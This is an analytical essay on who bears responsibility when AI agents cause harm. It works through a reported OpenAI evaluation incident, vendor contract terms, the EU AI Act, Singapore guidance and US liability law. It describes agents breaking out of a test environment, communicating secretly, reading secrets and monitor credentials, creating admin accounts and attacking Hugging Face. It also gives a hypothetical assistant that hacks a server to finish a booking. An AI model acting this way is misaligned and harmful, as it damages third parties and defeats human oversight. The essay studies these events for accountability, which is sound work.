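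On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody seems to have suspected OpenAI's own agents. Yet Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents working from short-lived test machines, apparently with software made for security research. In the previous three weeks, OpenAI's responders had twice found the company's agents out of bounds during security tests.

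A responder who remembered June and read Hugging Face's post had good reason to check, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Many people can run agents, and Hugging Face itself thought the attacker might be using an openly available model or a commercial one with its safeguards broken. But checking would have been worthwhile because the agents were still active. From 13 July they had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they went unnoticed for six days.

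The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI had both the information and the authority to stop the runs, but was still slow. The UK AI Security Institute took about an hour to shut down its own tests that month, though it had far fewer runs to look through. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend. OpenAI doesn't mention this as a cause, but colleagues who know about an earlier incident are harder to find on a Sunday.

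On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July staff found another version from that family still running. By then executives were receiving regular reports and the company had strong reason to stop these models, but it evidently still lacked a complete list of where they were running.

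### A gap inside one company

Combining the roles in one company removed one kind of gap in responsibility. Hugging Face knows whom to ask for an explanation, and OpenAI can blame only its own departments, whereas the firms in the records case could blame a vendor or a customer.

The result was instead close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap, in which people don't realise that a duty is theirs. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour didn't fit its usual categories. A security responder looks for intruders and damaged systems, while a researcher who studies model behaviour would be more interested in agents that had learned to cooperate without permission, but might not think to call the security team about them. Both groups could do their jobs reasonably well without anyone being responsible for combining their observations.

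This makes it hard to say what "OpenAI" knew. If a company knows whatever its staff learn in the course of their work, then OpenAI knew by the end of June that its agents were communicating, breaking the rules on internet access and moving around its network. That is a good reason to blame the company, because running a company includes getting information to the people who need it. It's a much weaker reason to blame any particular person, because the team that saw the messages in May may not have been able to stop anything, and the leaders who could stop things in July hadn't heard about the messages. Anyone who wants to blame an individual has to look for the person who decided how staff would pass on warnings, or who chose the people to watch these tests.

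### Was it negligence?

OpenAI's first announcement called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. OpenAI adds that it had tested the environment beforehand and that the agents escaped through unknown flaws. On this view, the earlier signals look clear only in hindsight. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, agrees that the event was unprecedented. He also saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, but that is little defence against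 a charge of negligence, which requires no malice.

Critics first focused on the design of the test environment. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that several security specialists blamed human error. Martin Boone thought an isolated environment should have had no physical connection to the internet. Dan Guido pointed out that the isolation had failed while the models' safeguards were switched off. After OpenAI published its report in August, attention shifted to what its staff had known. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls for the company to replace its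 management, and for the board to be held liable if it does nothing.

The way the incident ended can fairly be called unprecedented, but the word fits the steps leading up to it less well. Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI's agents had already communicated in secret, reached the internet against the rules and taken over an internal service. On 26 May, in unrelated research, some had used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July attack, and it isn't clear that anyone noticed the episode at the time. The models' abilities should not have come as a surprise either. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) says in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led the group to expect models capable of such an attack. Those assessments covered what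 models could do, and OpenAI had its own evidence from May and June of what they might do without being asked.

OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents might hack someone, because it had trained them to hack, turned off their safeguards and already seen them reach the internet. In its defence, nobody could reasonably have predicted how it would happen, with hundreds of agents organising themselves and attacking another company because of a check that the scorer didn't make. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, so judging the agents one at a time would have understated the danger. The response on 5 and 6 July was also serious work.

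Hindsight is a reasonable defence for 27 June, when the people on duty knew only part of the story, but a poor one for May, when the internal team recognised that the internet access was against the rules. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says "should have", which comes close to admitting fault. Press coverage tended to use the milder wording, as in Metz and Stone's Bloomberg story, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

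The missing monitors are harder to excuse. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. But the company was already running monitors of this kind elsewhere, and it left them off an evaluation in which a highly capable model was practising attacks with its usual safeguards disabled. OpenAI had a good reason to disable the filters that block hacking, since they would have kept the evaluation from measuring what the model could do, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts someone.

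DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and added no safeguards. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many day-to-day security decisions. When journalists asked Brockman about the incident in July, he avoided answering because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026).

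If this account is right, it weakens OpenAI's defence more than anything in the technical report, because people who could have ordered monitoring were warned that it was missing. The account relies on unnamed employees and on messages that the Times has seen but the public hasn't. It also doesn't show that any executive knew about the message board, or that the warnings concerned ExploitGym in particular. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

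On the facts published so far, OpenAI was probably negligent, chiefly because it left these tests unwatched and restarted them without gathering what its own staff already knew. The case against the on-call staff of 27 June is much weaker. They decided at a weekend with only part of the evidence, and no one had given them a rule for when to stop a run, which OpenAI has only since begun to write. They are still the people most exposed to blame, because OpenAI's report attributes the advice not to stop to "the on-call response staff" but doesn't say who restarted the evaluations ten days later, only that the workloads "resumed".

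## How do contracts, regulation and official guidance divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user?

OpenAI could have fixed most of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in on its own. A company that buys an agent can't, because it depends on a developer for the model and often on another company for the product built around it. Contracts decide most of what these companies owe one another, and regulation adds obligations in some places.

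### What each party can see, change and stop

The table below shows roughly how responsibility is usually divided for an agent that a company buys as a finished product. The two kinds of developer share a column, and the operator counts as part of the deployer.

| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Sees test results; changes it by retraining | Sees what the agent did in its own systems | Sees what appears on her screen |
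| Software around the model | Sees and changes the code | Changes the settings on offer | Changes a few settings at most |
| Credentials | Rarely knows what they open | Issues, limits and revokes its own | May lend the agent her own account |
| Task | Sees it only by inspecting the session | Sets rules on which tasks are allowed | Writes it and can change it |
| Monitoring | Sees requests to the model | Sees activity on its own systems | Sees her own session |
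| Shutdown | Can cut off access to the model | Can stop the agent and revoke its keys | Can stop her session, if she notices in time |

Judging the risk of a deployment takes knowledge from both the developer and the deployer. In the records case, only the records company could have found out that the key opened live data, and the model company was best placed to know how often its model searches for keys when it gets stuck. A deployer might not worry much about a key in a file if it expects the agent to stop and ask. A developer who knows that the agent may search for keys instead doesn't know where the deployer's keys are.

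Stopping an agent is also a joint job. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent can't make further decisions, but a deletion it has already requested will still go through. The deployer can revoke a key, but that is little use if the agent has created another account, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. Undoing the damage may depend on a company that isn't in the table, as when PocketOS had to wait for Railway to recover its data.

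No single party can warn all the others about an incident. When an agent misbehaves at one company, other companies using the same model need to hear about it, but only the developer knows who they are. The developer may not know about the incident unless the first company reports it.

A contract could split each of these duties between the two sides and require each to tell the other what it has learned, but the standard terms mostly don't do this.

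### What customers accept when they sign

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use its model Claude, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also decide whether outputs suit its purpose, and where a person should review them, "before using or sharing Outputs". This makes sense for a chatbot, because a person can check its answer before using it. But an agent acts on its outputs itself, for example by deleting a file, so the customer has to make these decisions before the task starts, without seeing the outputs.

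Anthropic's terms define an output as a response that the service generates, and it isn't clear that this includes a deletion. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but Anthropic tries to rule this out with a clause under which neither party counts as the drafter.

The limits on liability matter more. Neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and the terms exclude liability for lost data. Both limits apply to negligence and to foreseeable harm, as far as the law allows. If the records company had bought its agent on these terms and paid $20,000 in the year before it lost $5 million, it could recover at most 0.4% of the loss, and perhaps nothing.

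Anthropic makes one promise that favours the customer, an indemnity against claims that paid use of Claude infringes someone's intellectual property. Anthropic covers the customer's legal defence and any damages, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply. However, the indemnity excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with technology that Anthropic didn't supply, and an agent working in a customer's systems is nearly always combined with such technology.

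The customer gives an indemnity in return. It must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims that relate to the customer's inputs or data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, and this promise has no 12-month limit either. If the patient sued the records company over her lost file, Anthropic would owe the company nothing under its indemnity, because her claim has nothing to do with intellectual property. If she sued Anthropic instead, the records company might have to pay for Anthropic's defence. (Neither indemnity applies to the extent that a claim arises from the protected party's own fraud, wilful misconduct or breach of the law or the contract.)

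The usage policy therefore has financial consequences. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, clarifies the rules for high-risk uses such as health and finance, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by a British law firm, reports that the policy requires human oversight of high-impact decisions, and warns that a company may be at risk from its own users' conduct. A deployer whose reviewers approve such decisions without reading them might be in breach, and might then have to defend Anthropic as well as itself.

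Anthropic's terms allow but do not require it to suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the policy, and it accepts no liability for data or profits lost through a suspension. The terms also disclaim responsibility for features that other companies supply through its services, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* do the same for the marketplaces where customers can buy access to Claude. If a storage provider and a tool vendor write their terms in the same way, the customer will have several contracts, each disclaiming responsibility for what the other companies supply.

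None of this is unusual. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), another law-firm note, says that software suppliers typically sell their services "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard, and that a customer can bear all the liability even after configuring the agent correctly. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* gives an example from Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in making the risk look serious. Splunk's terms make the customer primarily responsible for reviewing and approving the AI's actions, and seem to require the customer to indemnify Splunk for claims that result from poor oversight. Splunk apparently remains liable for defects in its AI features. But if its customers are no better at spotting dangerous commands than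 Anthropic's testers were, many of them will have promised oversight they can't provide.

OpenAI's terms for one new product go further and limit customers' right to bring claims. The ChatGPT Business Hub, launched in November 2026, shows companies how they appear in ChatGPT and offers them a "Business Agent", a chatbot for their own business. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, the original terms could have affected claims unrelated to the product, such as copyright claims over a publisher's website. OpenAI narrowed them on 18 November, hours after Digiday asked about them. Businesses still give up certain claims that arise from their Business Agent, though one lawyer told Digiday that they could sue for damages.

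### The "solely responsible" clause

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, a law-firm note of 9 November 2026, warns that one of the biggest AI companies has rewritten its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The note doesn't name the company, but the description matches Meta. Anthropic also calls its contract "Commercial Terms", but it has no such clause. Under Meta's terms, customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with its AI features "and any resulting content", as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*.

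Advertisers had already accepted responsibility for what Meta's AI tools produced, but the older wording was written on the assumption that they had chosen to use the tools. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new clause also covers features that Meta switches on itself. Advertising agencies had found these features adding links, translating text and generating images unrequested in live campaigns, and at least one agency pulled its ads to remove the changes. To avoid this, advertisers have to keep switching the tools off in each campaign. Meta decides what the feature does and when it runs, but the advertiser is responsible for the result and may find out about it only when the altered ad is already public.

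The clause apparently isn't in force. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that Meta postponed the new terms from 30 October to 20 November, then paused them by 10 November. The Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) calls the pause indefinite and attributes it to an outcry over another provision, which let Meta crawl customers' websites and use the content to train AI. So the pause doesn't suggest that Meta has changed its mind about who should pay for its AI's mistakes.

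Meta's separate Business AI Terms also require companies that use its Business Agents to indemnify Meta for claims arising from that use, the National Law Review reports. If an agent on WhatsApp misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop may have to handle the customer's complaint and pay Meta's legal fees. The Commercial Terms of March 2024, which the paused version was meant to replace, limit Meta's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the past 12 months, according to an extract published by ConductAtlas.

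Meta has also used the phrase "solely responsible" in the terms of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it bought. Moltbook's old rules described agents as responsible for what they posted and asked their owners to monitor them. According to AI News' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*, the new terms give agents no legal standing and make each user solely responsible for their own agents. This is partly an improvement, because an agent can't pay or apologise, but the new terms still assign no responsibility to the companies that trained the agents.

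Contracts can't shift all responsibility, even between the parties who sign them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, lets a customer reverse some mistaken transactions made with an automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that sellers can't remove this right by contract.

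### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to matching each party's duties to what it can do. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The programmer who types the request has no separate role, because she acts for her employer.

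For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system seems to pose a risk, the deployer must suspend it and alert the provider.

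The provider builds the stop button, and the deployer supplies someone who knows how and when to use it. Article 26 also requires roughly what Romanchuk and Bondar found missing in code review, a person with both authority and understanding. It doesn't specify how many decisions that person can be expected to check, and even a well-trained reviewer with full authority can't read 400 changes a day. Article 14 may help, because it requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks and autonomy. If an agent can delete a volume in seconds, a regulator could reasonably argue that a stop button isn't enough and that the provider has to build in automatic limits.

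The duties fit agents better than the roles do. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose rather than what it can access. The category covers certain safety-related products and a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Repairing a test environment isn't on the list, so the agent that deleted the clinics' records would probably fall outside these rules, even though a patient lost her surgery date as a result.

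A single instruction can also change what a general-purpose agent is used for. Suppose someone at the records company asks the coding agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The records company might then be legally responsible for the design of a system it can't change. The original provider has to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this duty by adding a line to its terms, and a cautious lawyer would presumably advise doing so.

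None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, the contract largely determines what a deployer in Europe can expect from its developer.

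### Singapore and the midnight booking

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information and training they need. Most of this falls to the deployer, which roughly matches the middle column of the table. The framework leaves deployers to settle the rest in contracts with their suppliers, but judging by the standard terms described above, a small customer is likely to get little.

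IMDA's discussion paper of May 2026 discusses what happens when this fails. The Business Times column by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency retells one of the paper's examples. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to book her a class at midnight. The agent can't reach her data because a server is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server. It gets the data but also leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning shows that it recognised this as a serious step and would normally have checked with her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

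Each party has an excuse. The company that trained the model has never heard of the server's owner, and the company that sells the assistant never told it to hack anything. The woman asked only for a class and was asleep during the cyberattack. If she set up the assistant herself, she is user, operator and deployer at once, which would make her answerable for the attack. Consumer terms can also make the user responsible, as Anthropic's do for all "Actions" that its service takes for them.

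That result seems clearly wrong, and the table helps explain why. The woman could change only the task, which had nothing wrong with it. The agent had already worked out that it ought to ask her, but it lacked a rule to treat no answer as a refusal. The model company could have trained it to follow that rule, and the assistant's vendor could have blocked it from touching systems that had refused it access.

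The column says that nobody could have predicted the hack, and leaves open whether even the general kind of harm was foreseeable when the task was to book a class. It might not have been in May, but since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July, a developer who sells a personal assistant would have trouble claiming that nobody had thought of it.

IMDA's paper doesn't assign final liability for the booking. The column ends with a test of whether companies can show that they did what a sensible business would have done. The test is reasonable for the two companies in the example, but it doesn't much help the people whose information leaked, because they can't see what either company did. The column notes that finding the cause may require training data, logs and proprietary code that an ordinary consumer will never be able to access.

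### Why agents don't fit the cloud model

When companies began renting computers from cloud providers, they faced a similar problem and solved it by dividing security into layers. The provider secures the data centres, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. According to SiliconANGLE, early customers often wrongly assumed that the provider was protecting their data. Once they understood the division, they could act on it, because each side could inspect and repair its own layer.

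The PocketOS case partly fits this model, since Railway controlled what happened when a deletion request arrived and PocketOS controlled where it kept the token. The agent doesn't fit, because a rented machine does what the customer's software tells it to, whereas an AI model makes its own choices inside the customer's layer. When an agent finds a token and uses it, the tendency to look for tokens comes from the developer and the token comes from the customer. The combination could therefore delete the records even if each layer passed its own inspection.

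Permissions don't solve this either. SiliconANGLE describes an agent with approved access to a customer database and to e-mail, which sends confidential records to the wrong person. Nobody has broken into anything and every permission is valid, but the company has leaked its customers' data. (The article later files the Hugging Face break-in under this heading as well, which contradicts its own earlier and more accurate description of those actions as unauthorised.)

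The line between layers also moves whenever the developer releases a new model, because a customer who keeps the same settings can get an agent that behaves quite differently. It can behave better, as with the models that followed Claude Mythos 5, or worse, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it gave newer models the same internet access as older ones.

SiliconANGLE proposes assigning responsibility by tracing a decision rather than the technology stack: what the business wanted, who gave the agent authority, what it did, what changed as a result and how the business recovers. Vendors would be responsible for safe default settings, clear controls and records that nobody can alter. Customers would be responsible for the purpose, how much authority they delegate and the decision to resume work after a failure. Both would agree in advance on when an action needs approval, how to preserve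 evidence and how to contain an incident.

These shared duties are close to the ones that no party in the table can carry out alone. But the proposal comes from industry analysts, who don't claim it has been tested. Vendors would also have to accept duties that many of their contracts now disclaim. A customer who wants a vendor to preserve evidence or help contain an incident will have to negotiate for it, and the record-keeper for forty dental clinics has less bargaining power than a bank.

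### Are deployers told enough?

A deployer who accepts responsibility for everything an agent does under its account needs to know what the agent is likely to do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23.

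Large customers may learn more under confidentiality agreements, and some developers have probably published more since the index collected its data. Published results can also be too general. A model's overall safety score is little help in predicting how a product will behave when it gives the model tools, a memory and standing instructions. The records company would have wanted to know what the agent does when it runs into an error and finds a key that nobody gave it.

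Sometimes the developer doesn't know a model's risks either. Anthropic published its figures on Mythos 5's recklessness only after the model had broken into real systems. Fuller disclosure in the spring wouldn't have helped customers much if Anthropic hadn't yet run the tests.

Even when a developer knows that a model takes dangerous shortcuts, the duty to share information falls mostly on customers. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to answer its reasonable requests for information about whether they are following the usage policy, and to report promptly if someone compromises their account. The terms don't require Anthropic to warn customers when it learns of such behavior, though it did publish what it found about Mythos 5.

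A deployer that asks for test results and gets none knows that it can't predict the agent. If the negligence view is right, the deployer is to blame if it still gives the agent access to forty clinics' records. A developer that had the results and withheld them is in a worse position, because it can hardly claim that the customer accepted a risk only the developer knew about.

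## Whom can an injured party hold liable under existing law?

A contract divides a loss only among the companies that signed it. An injured party who did not sign has to rely on the general law, most of which is older than AI agents.

Suppose the records company's coding agent runs out of disk space while building a test environment. It searches the internet and finds a password that a piano tuner's web designer left in public code by mistake. The tuner has never heard of the company. The agent uses the password to log into a server in her home and deletes her files to make room for its own. In 40 seconds she loses her family photographs and two years of customer bookings, which costs her about $30,000 in work.

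Before the injured party can sue anyone, she has to find out whose agent harmed her. Even Hugging Face, which has its own security staff, couldn't identify its attacker when it announced the break-in. Assume that the records company notices the login and tells her, and that everyone involved is in California.

### Negligence

An injured party's best claim is probably negligence. According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Washington discussion of rogue agents, she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury.

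A duty of care is relatively easy to establish because California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, whether or not they have a contract with the victim.

Because the agent acted autonomously, the main dispute is whether the harm was foreseeable. The records company will argue that nobody could have predicted a login to a piano tuner's server. The tuner will answer that the company only had to foresee the general kind of harm, an agent breaking into someone else's computer. Cyprus Mail reports that this argument could become easier to make if such break-ins become more frequent. Her claim is therefore stronger than it would have been before the July 2026 disclosures.

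The agent's speed affects causation. Nobody could have stepped in within 40 seconds, so she can't argue that the operator caused her loss by not watching. She has to point to something the company could have done beforehand, such as blocking the agent from logging into outside machines.

Not knowing the agent's environment is a weaker defense, because the legal test includes what the company should have known. If a quick check would have shown that the agent could reach the whole internet, the company can't defend itself by saying it didn't check. Mondaq expects the standard of care to develop quickly, and suggests that running a fairly autonomous system with little oversight may seem reasonable today and negligent later. Official guidance such as Singapore's framework isn't binding in California, but a lawyer could use it to show what careful companies do.

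Her loss may be harder to recover than she expects, because American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss and haven't agreed on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. She also can't see how the company configured the agent, so she needs its documents and probably an expert to interpret them, which could easily cost more than $30,000.

The records company is the obvious defendant, since it provided the environment the agent ran in. The model company is harder to hold liable unless the injured party can show that the company knew its model searched for passwords and did too little about it.

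### What AB 316 takes away

The records company might also argue that it did nothing to her server and that the agent acted on its own. California has not allowed defendants to blame an AI's autonomy since Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Those three verbs cover the model company, the tool vendor, the records company and perhaps the programmer.

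The section still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and offer evidence that other people or entities were at fault (GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces this part in full). According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the state Senate, amendments in September 2025 clarified how the bill would affect such defences and evidence.

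So the records company can't argue that the agent did it, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it. A jury may find these hard to tell apart. If courts accepted the first argument, it would end the case however careless the company had been. The second is about whether the company took enough care, and the tuner can answer it with evidence of earlier break-ins. The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The law gives the tuner no new claim, so she still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. It bars the people behind a machine from using its autonomy as an excuse, but they can still make most of Matthias's argument about unpredictability.

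The part about other people's fault could cost her money, because a jury might put some of the blame on the web designer who published the password, and in some states she would have to collect that share from him. But an AI agent is presumably not a "person or entity", so the companies shouldn't be able to assign a share to the software, though Tibebu and Shemtaga's scheme allows this.

### Product liability

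A negligence claim depends on how a company behaved, but under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful. The tuner would bring a strict liability claim against the tool vendor or the model company, because the records company only used the agent.

An injured party who sues under product liability law first has to persuade a court that the agent is a product. The most useful decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go forward, as Dickinson Wright notes. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction may make it easier to classify agents than chatbots as products, since an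 action such as deleting a file doesn't express an idea. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design was defective.

Next, the tuner must show that the product was defective. Mondaq suggests that a plaintiff could point to missing guardrails, a lack of human approval for high-stakes actions or inadequate testing, and that a court would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. She could argue that the product should always ask before it uses a password nobody gave it. The vendor will reply that it offered an approval setting and the records company switched it off. She could answer that a product that can do irreversible damage in 40 seconds needs a safeguard the customer can't turn off so easily.

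Rare failures are particularly hard to prove. If break-ins are as uncommon as they were in Anthropic's tests, the tuner's expert could re-run the agent many times without seeing one. The log of the actual run is better evidence, but the defendants or their customer holds it.

She could also argue that the vendor failed to warn the records company about how the vendor's agent behaves. This claim fails if the vendor gave a clear warning and the company ignored it, even though the warning did not protect her.

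Product liability fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly because strict liability usually applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. A developer may therefore face fewer kinds of claims over a dangerous model it is still testing than over a safer one it has sold.

### The law of agency

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. An employer is usually liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this rule covered AI agents, the tuner could win without proving that the records company had done anything wrong.

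The law probably doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The law firm Dickinson Wright thinks this counts against companies, because an instrument can't go off on a "frolic of its own", the traditional excuse for employers whose staff were pursuing private business. But the firm overlooks that this also hurts the injured party. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness as well as its own, whereas someone whose tool injures a stranger is normally liable only if she was careless with it. If the agent is a tool, the company loses its excuse, but the injured party normally has to prove that the company itself was negligent.

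The rest of agency law is mostly about authority. A company gives actual authority through its instructions and settings, or by repeatedly allowing a kind of task. It creates apparent authority when its conduct leads outsiders to believe that the agent may act for it. These rules help a customer who relied on what an agent told her, but the tuner never dealt with the records company's agent. Ratification might help the tuner more. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act can be treated as having authorised it. If the company had discovered the login and kept using her disk for another week, it could hardly claim that the agent had acted without permission.

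*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a company's liability for its chatbot's statements, but it wouldn't help the tuner much. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and it awarded him about C$812, including fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt's claim also rested on his having relied, as a customer, on a statement by the airline, whereas the tuner's only complaint is a broken server.

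*Mobley v. Workday* goes further, but under employment discrimination law. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at companies that used it. A federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The alleged agent is Workday itself, a company that can agree to do a job and pay damages. The decision is preliminary. It suggests that a vendor can't always leave its customer to face the claims alone, but it doesn't make the records company liable for what its software does to a stranger.

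### Hacking without a hacker

If a person had logged into the tuner's server and deleted her files, she would have a strong claim under the hacking laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Her loss is probably large enough, but nobody at the records company intended the access or knew about it until afterwards.

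Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the CFAA can apply when the "actor" is an autonomous agent, and according to Cyprus Mail no court has worked out how to judge intent in such a case. The CFAA has a provision on recklessly causing damage, but that too requires intentional access. (A bill before the US Senate would change the position.)

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is somewhat easier to apply. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it, and a company can cause access by running an agent that logs in. But the tuner would still have to prove that the records company acted knowingly. AB 316 doesn't relieve her of that burden, because it only bars a defence. Her case would be much stronger if the company had already seen its agent log into strangers' machines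 and kept running it.

Only one appeals court has ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. In March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this case allowed a platform to shut out another company even if users had willingly given that company their passwords.

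The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals set aside the order on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either the federal or the Californian statute because "the user", not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

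The ruling is narrow. It concerned a preliminary order, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court confined its answer to the facts presented, in which a person asked for something on a website and an assistant went there to get it. A court could easily rule differently if an agent ran on its developer's own servers or went somewhere its user had never mentioned.

In the tuner's case, the tool vendor would cite this ruling to argue that any access was the programmer's. The programmer would reply that she asked for a test environment and did not know the server existed. If a court accepted both arguments, the claim would fail against both of them even though the software did break in, because the vendor would not have accessed the server and the programmer would not have done so intentionally.

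The Perplexity ruling would help OpenAI less. In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it can't attribute the access to a customer.

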